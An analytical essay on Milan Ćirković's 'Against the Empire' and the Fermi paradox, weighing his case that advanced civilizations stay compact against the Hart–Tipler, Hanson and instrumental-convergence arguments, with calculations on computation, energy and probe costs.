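# Ćirković's "Against the Empire": city-states versus expansionist civilizations

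## The Fermi paradox and the two models of an advanced civilization

Milan Ćirković's *Against the Empire* (2008) is a paper about the long-term future of technological civilizations, human or alien. Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues that advanced civilizations are more likely to perfect their use of the resources around them than to spread across the Galaxy. If he is right, the absence of galactic empires is only weak evidence that nobody else exists, because advanced civilizations would be unlikely to build them.

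Ćirković is trying to answer the Fermi paradox: the Galaxy seems old and large enough to have produced many civilizations, yet astronomers see no sign of any. The name comes from a question the physicist Enrico Fermi asked at lunch, "Where is everybody?" According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Fermi was asking whether interstellar travel is feasible. Two later writers, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler, made the inference from "they are not here" to "they do not exist." The distinction mattered in practice because the Hart–Tipler argument once served as a reason for killing NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI).

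### The Hart–Tipler argument

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. Apart from the possibility that we are alone, he saw four kinds of possible explanation: aliens cannot travel between the stars, they choose not to, they have not had time to reach Earth, or they came here and left.

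Hart thought interstellar travel was hard but feasible. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need 88 years to reach Sirius. If its fusion engine turned a third of the available energy into motion, it would set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. There has also been enough time to settle the Galaxy, which is about 10 billion years old. If settlers reached the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and each colony later sent out ships of its own, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years without pauses, or in roughly twice that time if each colony waited about one voyage's length before launching the next ship. If aliens were willing and able to come but were still on their way, the first of them must have started within the last 2 million years, which Hart considered a remarkable coincidence.

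The city-state model explains the absence of alien visitors by a choice not to expand, and Hart had already objected to all explanations of this kind. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega preferred contemplation to travel in 600,000 BC, their descendants a thousand years later might feel differently. Even if the Vegans never changed their minds, their choice would not explain the absence of visitors from Procyon or Altair. Such an explanation works only if it holds for every species at every stage of its history, which Hart found implausible.

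Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan version of a 1980 paper, made expansion far cheaper by replacing Hart's settlers with self-replicating probes. Each probe is a machine of roughly human intelligence that mines asteroids or other debris, builds copies of itself and its rocket, and launches the copies toward the next stars. The rockets of his day, with help from the gravity of Jupiter and the Sun, could reach about 0.0003 of the speed of light. At that speed, a 5-light-year trip would take some 17,000 years, and the probes would still cover the Galaxy in about 300 million years. At 5 percent of the speed of light, the same trip would take 100 years. Tipler allowed another 100 years for building the copies, so the frontier would advance 5 light-years every two centuries and cross a disc 100,000 light-years wide in 4 million years. He estimated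 that the first slow probes would cost about 3 billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo program. Later probes would add nothing to the cost because they would be built from local material.

Tipler argued that all living things have a phase in which they disperse, so at least some groups within some species would try this, even if others did not want to. One working machine is enough, and it would keep going even if its builders died. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) went further, claiming that nothing can halt a species' expansion once it leaves its home planet.

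Ćirković accepts the arithmetic behind the paradox. His review *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) gives the time needed to colonize the Galaxy as 1 to 100 million years. It adds that the median Earth-like planet is about 1.9 billion years older than Earth, which makes the absence of visible civilizations harder to explain. Even at 100 million years each time, a civilization with that head start would have had time to colonize the Galaxy nineteen times.

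### The premise that some civilizations expand

Expansion is also built into the field's vocabulary. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by their energy use. A Type II civilization uses the output of a whole star and a Type III civilization that of a whole galaxy, which makes spreading from one star to billions look like the natural next step. The economist Robin Hanson later gave the name Great Filter to whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter leads to a lasting, expanding civilization, and he drew from it a warning about humanity's prospects. Because his definition requires expansion, a civilization that lasts a billion years around one star has not passed the filter.

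Hart, Tipler and Hanson all rely on the premise that at least some long-lived civilizations expand, though most need not. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), which sets out the reasons for looking for such civilizations in other galaxies, states the premise conditionally, saying that if any spacefaring civilizations exist, galaxy-spanning ones should too.

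The opponents Ćirković names in 2008 are Hanson, whom he quotes at length, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on existential risk he cites for the same outlook. He replies "But why should they" to Hanson's claim that our descendants have a decent chance of colonizing other stars and galaxies. Neither Hart nor Tipler appears among his 77 references. The omission is odd, because he attacks the premise their argument depends on, and he knew their work. In a footnote two years earlier, he had suggested that the paradox should carry both their names.

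Ćirković makes a weaker claim, that advanced civilizations are "more likely" to optimize than to expand, and a stronger one, that the share of evolutionary pathways leading to galactic empires is "very small or vanishing". Only the stronger claim is enough to answer Hart's argument. Suppose there are 1,000 advanced civilizations over the history of the Galaxy, each with an independent 1% chance of becoming an empire. Any given civilization will almost certainly stay compact, but the chance that no empire ever arises is about 1 in 23,000.

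An explanation of the Fermi paradox must hold for practically every civilization, not only for some, a requirement known as non-exclusivity. Ćirković applies it to rival explanations, calling those based on catastrophes suspicious because it is unclear whether the catastrophes would strike everywhere, so it is fair to apply it to his own. His explanation can meet the requirement only if civilizations' choices are not independent, that is, if something common to all advanced civilizations pushes them the same way. His main candidates for this common influence are the loss of biological motives and the physics of computation.

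### The empire-state and the city-state

Ćirković writes about advanced technological civilizations (ATCs). An ATC is safe from most existential risks, barring something that destroys the universe, and can manipulate matter on a large scale with almost arbitrary precision. For most of his argument, he also assumes that it is postbiological, meaning that it no longer consists of, or takes its shape from, organisms that reproduce and evolve by natural selection. A society of uploaded minds or of machines would qualify.

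He then sets up two models of what an ATC does with its powers.

| | Empire-state | City-state |
|---|---|---|
| What limits growth | Soft limits, easy to overcome | Hard limits from signal delay, bandwidth and noise, plus some that the civilization sets for itself |
| What it pursues | More resources and more observers, indefinitely or for astronomical ages | The best use of what it has, above all for computation |
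| How much space it uses | A large volume of the Galaxy, on the way to Type III | Its home system, possibly some neighboring ones |
| What others can see | Engineering on a scale visible from other galaxies | Very little, because an efficient system wastes little |

An ATC by definition uses all the energy of its home system, so a city-state is already Type II on Kardashev's scale. Ćirković nonetheless thinks the scale has little value for actual searches, presumably because it ranks civilizations by how much energy they consume, while a city-state tries to get more out of the same amount.

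The definitions do not require the rows of the table to go together. A civilization devoted to computation might well want a second star's worth of computers. Computation favors a small volume mostly because of signal delay. Sirius is close by galactic standards, but sending a message there and getting a reply would take more than 17 years, so a mind or an economy that depends on fast internal communication loses efficiency as it spreads. This is a reason against one integrated civilization across many stars, but a weaker reason against founding separate ones.

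Ćirković calls both models "oversimplified and extreme" and expects real civilizations to mix them. That is sensible, but it makes the border between the models important, because a civilization that takes enough from the empire model brings the paradox back.

### Cases near the border

Ćirković explicitly allows a city-state to mine nearby systems and ship the material home, because fetching resources is different from "truly colonizing" the place they come from. The difference matters for Hart's argument, since his frontier moves only when colonies found further colonies. But Ćirković gives no radius at which the mining has to stop. If Hart's 100 stars within 20 light-years are scaled up at constant density, a civilization that mines out to 200 light-years is working about 100,000 systems, which stretches the term "city-state." It would still hold only a millionth of the Galaxy's roughly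 100 billion stars, and its ships would probably never have come near the Sun. For the purposes of the paradox, the mining radius can be large as long as it stays bounded.

A civilization can also leave home. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), Ćirković and Bradbury proposed the migration hypothesis, which holds that advanced civilizations will tend to move outward from the inner galactic disc, where starlight warms their surroundings, because computers run more efficiently in the cold. They would stop where matter becomes too scarce to make further travel worthwhile. They would travel slowly, as stored information, and use almost all their energy to speed up and slow down. The 2006 paper contrasts the "city-state" with the "colonial empire", and in 2008 Ćirković says that relocation leaves the optimizing model intact, so "home" has to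 mean wherever the civilization is currently concentrated, not where it began.

The weak point is the assumption that everyone moves. If a tenth of the population stays behind, one move has produced two civilizations, which is the first step in the chain of colonization Hart describes. Ćirković and Bradbury partly answer this by arguing that signal delay makes it hard for a tightly integrated civilization to split off an intelligent part and send it far from the rest. They also partly answer another of Hart's objections, that nobody can test explanations based on a civilization's choices, because they name a place to look, a ring near the edge of the Galaxy. But they expect its inhabitants to be hard to detect, so a failed search there would not settle much.

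The most awkward case is a civilization that stays home but sends monitoring probes everywhere, which is what Ćirković expects city-states to do. They would watch the Galaxy closely with "big eyes", "big ears" and tiny interstellar probes, much as the Greek city-states kept agents and scouts abroad. But Tipler's argument requires only a probe that copies itself, not colonists. Monitoring a hundred billion stars from one home system would take a great many probes, so self-copying is the obvious way to make them, and a machine that can turn an asteroid into another probe can also turn one into a habitat. Tipler considered that a faulty copy might lose the part of its program that keeps it under control. A single error of this kind, or a single change of policy, could turn a city-state with self-copying probes into an empire.

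Small probes would at least not contradict what we observe. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, point out that probes of 1 to 10 meters could be in the Solar System unnoticed. The physicist Gregory Matloff makes the same point in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* He notes that the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, holds some 100 million objects, and we have examined two of them. Fact A concerns settlers, so a few silent probes are compatible with it. The monitoring civilization therefore counts as a city-state as long as its probes only watch and do not build anything from local matter.

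### Transcension, sustainability and containment

The futurist John Smart also expects advanced civilizations to become compact, and Ćirković cites him as reaching very similar conclusions from different premises. *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) proposes that a universal developmental process leads all sufficiently advanced civilizations to ever denser and smaller forms of computing and finally into something like a black hole. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), published on Centauri Dreams, Smart speculates that these civilizations may all connect with one another there. A city-state, by contrast, remains in ordinary space, relies on known physics and monitors its surroundings.

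Haqq-Misra and Baum attribute the lack of evidence for extraterrestrial civilizations to resource depletion. In their sustainability solution, exponential growth consumes resources faster than nature replaces them, so fast-expanding civilizations either slow down or collapse. Slow-growing civilizations may still be colonizing the Galaxy, but too slowly to have reached us. The argument does not require them to be postbiological or to prefer staying home.

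Ćirković takes the containment scenario from a 2004 paper by Parkinson, in which efficient city-states hold back any neighbor that tries to build an empire. City-states would then be the reason there are no empires, not just the usual outcome. This would ease the non-exclusivity problem, because a few effective enforcers could prevent empires even though thousands of independent choices cannot. Containment would also require city-states to act far from home, and Ćirković and Bradbury had doubted that policing the Galaxy even against supernovae could ever be worth the effort.

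## Whether a postbiological civilization would still want to expand

Ćirković needs something that pushes nearly all advanced civilizations the same way, and his first candidate is a change in what they want. He thinks most futurists are inconsistent about this. They expect our descendants to become uploads or machines, and they explain human behavior, including conquest and settlement, by natural selection. Yet they also expect those descendants to keep pursuing Darwinian ends with better tools. Ćirković calls this view "old-fashioned, illogical and ultimately untenable." His own argument runs roughly as follows:

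1. Life on Earth, including human life, has spread because natural selection favored organisms that filled every available niche, escaped their competitors and left many offspring.
2. Natural selection no longer shapes postbiological beings, so they lose these drives.
3. Advanced technological civilizations are postbiological.
4. The usual reason for expecting advanced civilizations to expand therefore does not apply to them.

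Uploaded minds have no genes to pass on and no minimum population to maintain, and copying them changes what words like "parent" and "kin" mean. They might still evolve, but by other mechanisms, such as the direct inheritance of acquired traits.

Ćirković recognizes that the premise about history leaves out some motives. Empires also expanded to gain wealth, and some to win converts. He dismisses religious fervor in a sentence. He expects nanotechnology to remove the economic motive by making much better use of resources, but adds that it would prompt a "silicon colonization" of valuable cosmic resources in place of direct human presence. Replacing humans with machines does not help resolve the Fermi paradox, because Tipler's argument works even if only machines spread.

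The premise about lost drives is weaker still. A drive that selection produced does not vanish when selection stops. If a woman who longs to see other stars uploads her mind, the upload will long to see them too, until somebody edits the wish out or it fades. In a later paper, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), Ćirković treats the suppression of biological drives as the essence of postbiological evolution. This makes the premise true by definition, but then it is much less obvious that every advanced civilization becomes postbiological. Expansion could also begin before the drives are gone. He mentions the historian Arnold Toynbee's idea of a "metabiological" phase, which he reads as a stage between the biological and the postbiological, with some of the old imperatives still in force. A few centuries of that would be long enough to launch self-copying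 probes, which would keep spreading even if the civilization later lost its wish to expand.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that we can't assume a postbiological civilization would expand. It would have no Darwinian reason either to leave home or to stay there. Ćirković writes that there is no proof that pathways leading to galactic colonization are more than a vanishing fraction of those possible. His answer to the paradox depends on their being a vanishing fraction, which is also unproven. He therefore has to find a new motive that favors staying.

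### What might replace the old drives

Sociobiology explains social behavior by natural selection. Ćirković proposes a "post-sociobiology" that would explain the social behavior of postbiological societies by identifying whatever stays constant in their development. He admits that nobody knows what it would contain, but suggests the Intelligence Principle of Steven Dick, a historian of science, as one possible ingredient. Dick holds that the central force in cultural evolution is the drive to maintain, improve and perpetuate knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved."

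Ćirković himself adds that one plausible measure of a civilization's success is how far it can shape its surroundings to its wishes. He argues that perfectionists will prefer to work on a digital environment because it can take any form, whereas matter will always resist to some degree. They can use small probes to learn about the rest of the Galaxy without living there.

Both proposals describe a civilization that cares about computation. Such a civilization might lose interest in planets, but it would still need physical computers to run its virtual worlds, and if it wanted larger or more detailed worlds, it would eventually want more hardware. Dick's principle sets no limit on how far intelligence will be improved, so it predicts that somebody will build more computers if doing so would improve intelligence.

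Ćirković has a better answer to the claim that civilizations will have to leave when their stars die. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of the dead star holds at least ten times as much. An efficient civilization could therefore stay near home for cosmological ages, though it could still choose to leave.

His main illustration is the society of uploaded minds in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. These minds live in virtual cities, copy themselves easily, and can send the copies on intergalactic journeys and later merge with those that are willing. None of the biological pressures applies to them, yet Ćirković describes them as "expanding freely, in many different ways". The example supports his claim that Darwinian motives can disappear, but it also shows that expansion can continue without them, because copying makes travel so easy that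 curiosity is a sufficient motive. He could reply that a traveler who comes home and merges has not founded a colony, and that some of Egan's cities are inward-looking, though those cities do not stop the others from sending travelers. Ćirković quoted the passage again in 2019, including the words about expanding, to show that postbiological societies would be peaceful, a claim it supports better.

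### Resources as a means to other ends

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. This thesis, known as instrumental convergence, does not depend on biology, so Ćirković's argument does not refute it. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems can use the energy of a second star to prove more of them. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, applies the thesis to alien civilizations, arguing that self-preservation and the pursuit of resources would give an advanced one reason to remove threats to its existence. He uses this to defend the idea that aliens might be active on Earth today. Few astronomers would agree with him about that, but a city-state that wants to survive still has a reason to look beyond its own system.

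One possible reply for Ćirković is that distant resources serve some goals much better than others. Signal delay makes a computer around Sirius nearly useless to a single mind that wants to think faster, but not to a civilization that wants to prove as many theorems as possible, since separate computers can work in parallel. The delay favors remaining a city-state only if civilizations care more about having one integrated system than about the total amount of thinking, and there is no obvious reason why all of them should.

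The other reply is that a goal can have a limit. A civilization that wants a trillion citizens to live well may find everything it needs around one star. It would still want to survive, though, and a single disaster could destroy a civilization that lives around only one star. Modest goals therefore limit how far a civilization spreads but may not keep it in one place.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov reaches a conclusion close to Ćirković's without assuming that civilizations become postbiological. He published his argument in May 2026 in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. According to Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Popov expects civilizations to hand more of their strategic decisions to AI as those decisions become too complex for their members. If the case for spreading across the Galaxy rests mainly on prestige or romance,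 a rational AI adviser will reject it. Universe Today also reports Popov's view that a truly rational AI would reject such human-like motives for space travel. His version has the advantage that AI could restrain a civilization earlier, while its members still have all their biological drives.

Ivliev agrees about prestige but replies that rationality is relative to goals. An AI that serves people who want to preserve their knowledge will look for good ways to do so, and keeping backups around other stars is one. By the same logic, an AI whose makers truly want glory would help them get it. He argues that backups are worthwhile if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys a civilization confined to one place, *V* is the value it puts on its survival and heritage, and *c* is the cost of a backup program. Since he expects *c* to be tiny, almost any concern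 for survival would justify some backups.

The inequality supports far less expansion than an empire requires. Suppose each site has an independent 10% chance of destruction over a billion years. One site then leaves a 10% chance of losing everything, three sites leave one in a thousand, and six leave one in a million. After that, another site adds almost no protection. Shared dangers, such as a design flaw in every copy, would weaken the protection, but more copies with the same flaw would not help much. Ivliev's scenario involves between a million and a billion sites, and a civilization would need a motive other than survival, such as scientific curiosity, to expand that far.

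### Selection among those who leave

Robin Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998) poses a harder problem, because its argument does not depend on what a typical civilization wants. If groups differ in how eagerly they colonize, the ones that settle fastest come to dominate the frontier, whatever those who stay home prefer. Suppose one group in a thousand settles new systems, all groups start with equal holdings, and the settlers double theirs every 10,000 years while the other groups gain nothing. After 100,000 years the settlers own about half of all holdings, and after 200,000 years they own 99.9%.

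Ćirković describes the result as an advancing front of industry around a largely exhausted volume of space. He considers it almost a *reductio ad absurdum* of expansionism. Since we can foresee such waste so early in our history, he argues, advanced civilizations will commit to another course in time. But a bad outcome can happen even when everyone foresees it, as when fishing fleets empty a sea that every captain would rather keep stocked. To avoid Hanson's outcome, a civilization must bind all its members to an agreement before the first ships leave, and keep enforcing it afterward.

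Ćirković's more basic objection to such reasoning is that it extends natural selection into an era when it no longer operates. In 2019 he wrote that filling niches results from selection and is not an intrinsic property of life or intelligence. He cited Hanson's essay on the Great Filter as an example of the misuse of this idea. In a footnote, he referred to the "total and abject failure of inductivist reasoning" about transformative technologies, and postbiological evolution in particular. On this view, four billion years of selection on Earth do not show that selection will govern every later epoch.

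This is a good reply to anyone who simply extends the past into the future, but the argument of "Burning the Cosmic Commons" relies on a weaker assumption. Selection occurs wherever things make copies of themselves, the copies inherit differences, and some of those differences affect how many further copies are made. Genes meet these conditions, and software could too. Easy copying, which Ćirković cites as a break with biology, makes selection faster. Copying so accurate that no variants arise could stop it, as could central control over who may copy. Either is possible for a civilization with almost arbitrary control over matter, but Ćirković would have to argue that practically all such civilizations choose one or the other.

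Falling birth rates show why it is hard to predict whether a civilization will expand from what most of its members do. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, argues that medicine, contraception, and economic and social change lead intelligent species to have fewer children, and that depopulation may explain why we see no sign of other civilizations. If so, a species could lose its urge to multiply without becoming postbiological. But any group that keeps having large families, and passes on the habit, will make up a growing share of the population. Dougan also infers that machines will never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonizing space. This assumes the link between minds and expansion that Ćirković disputes.

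Continued selection may not favor intelligence forever, either. In *Permanence*, Ćirković examines an idea from a novel by Karl Schroeder, in which intelligence is an adaptation like any other and disappears when it is no longer useful. Schroeder's starfaring species are replaced on all their worlds by descendants so well adapted that they need no tools or culture. Ćirković takes the idea seriously but sees clear flaws in it. In any case, it would be poor support for the city-state model, because these species colonize many worlds before they decline.

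### The 2019 defense of space colonization

Ćirković's 2019 paper replies to the philosopher Émile Torres, who argued that space colonization would split humanity into many species locked in perpetual conflict, with enormous suffering. Ćirković repeats his 2008 view that aggression, territoriality and favoritism toward kin come from natural selection, so postbiological societies should leave them behind. He allows that ideologies could still cause conflict, but puts the burden of proof on those who think such causes would dominate. He adds that fanatics could spread their ideas more easily by radio signals or self-reproducing software than by war fleets.

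Later in the same paper, Ćirković returns to selection. Torres had relied on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine could in principle aim only to make paperclips. Ćirković accepts that such a machine is possible but denies that it would be common. If a "paperclip maximizer" and a "spaceship maximizer" started with the same resources, the second would easily defeat the first, leave descendants and "fill the universe with its spaceship-maximizing values". He concludes that pointless goals will be "driven to zero relative frequency."

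This is Hanson's argument applied to machines instead of colonists. It assumes inheritance, competition and unequal growth among postbiological agents, and the agent that builds spaceships wins. The contest may be closer than Ćirković thinks, since a clever paperclip maximizer would also build spaceships to make more paperclips. Both machines would then expand, which is worse for the city-state model.

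Ćirković's own distinction between scales of colonization best reconciles the two papers. Signals take minutes or hours to cross the Solar System, years or decades to travel between nearby stars, millennia to cross the Galaxy, and millions of years to travel between galaxies. He compares the delays between nearby stars to those in ancient empires, and accuses Torres of treating all these scales alike. A city-state can settle the whole Solar System and perhaps use some neighboring ones, and much of what he defends in 2019 needs no more than that. He puts the traditional estimate of the risk that an asteroid wipes out humanity at about 1 in 100 million per year, which would mean about ten such impacts in the next billion years. Settlements elsewhere in the Solar System would protect against most of them. A stray neutron star or black hole could wreck the whole system, but humanity could survive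 by moving to another star, which the city-state model permits.

Other parts of the 2019 paper go well beyond the neighborhood. Ćirković warns that if humans give up colonization, the second, third or 275th intelligent species will colonize the Galaxy instead, since there is no guarantee that all of them will hold back. His 2008 explanation of the silence depends on practically all of them holding back. His wording in the warning is too firm for a mere precaution against an unlikely rival. He also calls expansion a "default position" that we should be slow to discard, though he grants that it may fail in the postbiological era, whereas in 2008 he wrote that colonial expansion should not be a "default hypothesis." Those two statements are compatible, because the first is about what humanity should do and the second is about what we should predict of civilizations in general. But the spaceship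 maximizer is a prediction, and it contradicts the 2008 paper.

### Ethics, politics and history

In his 2008 paper, Ćirković also gives reasons for restraint that do not depend on the loss of biological drives. If simple life is common, widespread colonization will destroy alien biospheres. NASA already changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid any chance of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa. He argues that survival might excuse such damage, but that a civilization does not need to expand to survive as long as a city-state is viable. Taking resources that belong to another intelligent species would be plain aggression.

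This is a reasonable moral argument, but as a prediction it assumes that concern for alien microbes would survive a transition that is supposed to erase so many other human attitudes. It also leaves most of the Galaxy open to ethical settlers. Ivliev points out that ethical probes could avoid living worlds and use airless bodies, and Tipler's probes would get their material from asteroids anyway.

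The political argument is that armed expansion invites tyranny, because a state with large colonizing forces can turn them on its own citizens. The Greeks compared the Athenian Empire to a tyranny. Ćirković thinks totalitarianism is the most persistent danger an advanced civilization would still face, but he claims only a slight advantage here for the city-state. His 2019 paper reduces that advantage. In it, he argues that interstellar conquest is hardly worthwhile, because defenders have an overwhelming edge and billions of undefended stars are available. Colonists would then have little need for a large army.

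A city-state that must stay compact for a billion years has to deal with citizens who want to leave. In 2019 Ćirković called it repugnant to suppress diversity for the sake of peace and treated the freedom to diversify as a right. A city-state that respects this right will let dissenters go, and some of them may found colonies. Stopping them would require the kind of central power he fears.

Ćirković calls his historical argument "admittedly weakest." City-states flourished in Greece, medieval Italy, the Maya lands and many other places, while he counts no more than two dozen empires from Assyria to the United States. He thinks the current dominance of large states misleads us about what is normal. But the Fermi paradox depends on how much territory the expanders take, so the rarity of empires doesn't help resolve it if they absorb their neighbors. Some city-states also expanded by founding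 colonies. Corinth founded Syracuse, which then founded Kamarina, and Hart's frontier advances in the same way, with colonies founding further colonies.

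## Whether staying compact is cheaper, and whether it hides a civilization

Ćirković also suggests that physics might push all advanced civilizations the same way. This seems more promising than a change of motives, because the speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics are the same for everyone. But his 2008 paper combines three claims that need separate evidence: that spreading across the Galaxy uses more resources than it returns, that a compact civilization computes better, and that an efficient civilization is hard to see. A civilization might stay compact to compute faster even if expansion took few resources, and it could still be bright in the infrared.

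### Cold computers and slow signals

In 2006 Ćirković and Bradbury based their case on a limit to how many bits a computer can process with a given amount of energy:

I_max = ΔE/(k_B T ln 2)

Here ΔE is the energy in joules, T is the temperature in kelvins at which the computer sheds its heat, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The limit exists because erasing a bit removes a distinction between two states, so disorder must increase somewhere else. Moving that disorder into surroundings at temperature T takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, and at half that temperature it can erase twice as many. A computer can avoid most of this energy use by keeping its intermediate results and then running backward to clear them, but it must still erase bits to correct errors (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković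 2017, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*).

Suppose a civilization surrounds a Sun-like star with a shell of collectors and computers that absorbs all its light. At a radius of 1 astronomical unit (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun, the shell settles at about 394 K, where it radiates as much energy as it absorbs. At 100 AU, the shell radiates the same heat from 10,000 times the area, and its temperature falls to about 39 K. Each joule then powers ten times as many operations.

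The larger shell would need nearly four times the mass of the Earth, even if it were only a film of iron a thousandth of a millimeter thick. Light would also take about 28 hours to cross it, compared with 17 minutes for the smaller one. A processor that performs a billion steps a second would complete 100 trillion steps while a message crossed the larger shell. Because of this delay, or latency, a city-state has to trade speed against efficiency.

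The gain from cooling is also limited. Without refrigeration, which takes energy, a shell can't get colder than the 2.7 K radiation left over from the Big Bang. Cooling can therefore improve on a 1 AU shell by a factor of at most about 145, whereas the Galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars. Ten shells at 1 AU match one at 100 AU, and a civilization could also build large, cold shells around many stars.

Moving to the edge of the Galaxy, as Ćirković and Bradbury proposed, helps only a civilization that uses very little power for its size. By their figures for starlight near the Sun, a dark body here that produces no heat would be at about 3.5 K. The 39 K shell is warm because of the star inside it, and removing all the outside starlight would cool it by less than a thousandth of a degree.

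The remaining consideration, latency, matters only for some goals. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish goals that require contact, such as knowledge shared by the whole civilization, from goals that do not, such as local happiness or beauty.

Even a goal that requires contact across a civilization favors staying small only if the civilization needs to achieve it quickly. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilization that fills a supercluster of galaxies, which a message takes 326 million years to cross. If its matter lasted for 10³⁴ years, messages could still cross it more than 10²⁵ times. Sandberg and colleagues also note that slower operations waste less energy. A civilization that values efficiency above all, as Ćirković expects, therefore has a reason to compute slowly, and message delays matter less when computation is slow.

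### Living off a dead star

Ćirković applies the same estimate to white dwarfs, neutron stars and black holes: that a dead star's gravity holds at least ten times the energy of fusion. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns about 0.7% of its mass into energy. Matter spiraling into a non-rotating black hole releases about 6%, roughly eight times as much, and a rapidly spinning black hole can release several times more. Matter falling onto a neutron star releases at least ten times as much energy as fusion. But most stars, including the Sun, end as white dwarfs, which are much less dense. Matter falling onto the white dwarf the Sun will leave would release only about 0.01% of its mass, far less than fusion.

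A civilization that has a black hole, or can make one, has an enormous supply of energy. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star radiates about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, partly because much of its hydrogen never burns. At the Sun's present output, a solar mass of hydrogen would last about 10 billion years in an ordinary star, 100 billion years in a reactor that fused all of it, and 900 billion years if fed to a non-rotating black hole.

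With such reserves, a civilization wouldn't need to leave a dying star, but it would still benefit from having more stars, since a second solar mass would double either how long its energy lasts or how much power it can use. The reserves also make expansion less urgent. Other stars lose less than a thousandth of their mass while unused, so a civilization that can get energy from mass without fusion could wait billions of years and still find most of the supply there. The main risk of waiting is that another civilization takes it first.

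### What expansion costs

Ćirković doubts that interstellar expansion will ever be cheap unless physics allows a shortcut such as wormholes. He adds that colonial empires seem to have cost more than they earned, most clearly those of Spain and Portugal, and that conquering occupied systems would cost far more than settling empty ones. But both countries built their empires anyway, so poor returns do not reliably prevent expansion. The cost of conquest also does not apply to the first civilization to spread through an empty region, which is the case that matters for Hart's argument.

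Ćirković gives no figures for the cost. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Their plan has these steps:

1. Robots dismantle Mercury and turn half of it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the removal of more material, so the job takes about 31 years.
2. Electromagnetic launchers accelerate the probes, which then need to carry fuel only for braking.
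3. Each probe delivers a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself and other equipment from an asteroid. The authors justify the small mass partly by pointing to acorns, which weigh about a gram and build something very large.

A probe with a fission rocket for braking would weigh 35 metric tons at launch and travel at half the speed of light, fast enough to reach 116 million galaxies. Sending two probes to each would use about half an hour of the collectors' output. Fusion rockets would allow 80% of the speed of light and bring 762 million galaxies within reach, and launching those probes would use about six hours of output.

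These times depend heavily on the machine weighing only 30 grams. With a 500-ton machine, based on a detailed design from 1980, the launches would take 938 years with fission rockets and 11,400 years with fusion rockets. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. If intergalactic space held ten times as many large dust grains, getting beyond our local group of galaxies would be hard.

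Travel within the Galaxy can be much slower and use much less energy. Ivliev calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules. About that much sunlight falls on a square kilometer near the Earth in nine hours. Sending one such probe to each of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars would take about a hundredth of a second of the Sun's output. This leaves out braking, manufacturing and losses at launch, but even if the total were a million times higher, a city-state could easily supply it, because it would equal little more than three hours of the Sun's output.

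Ćirković himself had written with Bradbury in 2006 that compact civilizations could travel with "negligible energy expenditures." They expected more efficient computing to make up for the energy used in a move quickly by astronomical standards, possibly in less time than the journey took. If moving a whole civilization is worthwhile, it is hard to see why sending a copy would take too much energy.

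The economic case for staying compact is easier to defend if it rests on how little colonies would send home. Shipping matter back from a colony 100 light-years away would be slow, and a civilization that values only what happens at home might see no point in a colony even if it took very few resources to build. But a colony could send back proofs or discoveries by radio, and no physical law makes every civilization value only what happens at home.

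### Whether efficiency makes a civilization invisible

Ćirković compares an advanced civilization to a city at night. Light that escapes upward from street lamps wastes energy and makes the city visible from space. He argues that a civilization for which "every single photon counts" would waste so little energy that it would be nearly invisible.

The analogy works for stray light and radio leakage but not for heat. A more efficient lamp can draw less power, whereas Ćirković's city-state already draws all the power of its star. Its computers turn that energy into heat, which the shell must radiate as fast as it absorbs starlight, or it would keep getting hotter. A Sun-like star supplies about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, mostly as visible and near-infrared light, and the shell emits the same power as waste heat at longer wavelengths. The emission peaks at about 7 micrometers for the shell at 1 AU and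 74 micrometers for the one at 100 AU. Better computers would do more work with the same energy, but the shell would still emit the same amount of heat.

Ćirković and Bradbury accepted this in 2006, writing that astronomers should be able to detect advanced civilizations' infrared emission and distinguish it from that of normal stars, unless the civilizations went to great lengths to hide it. Two years later, Ćirković wrote that compact civilizations would "easily pass unnoticed" even by much better equipment, especially in remote parts of the Galaxy.

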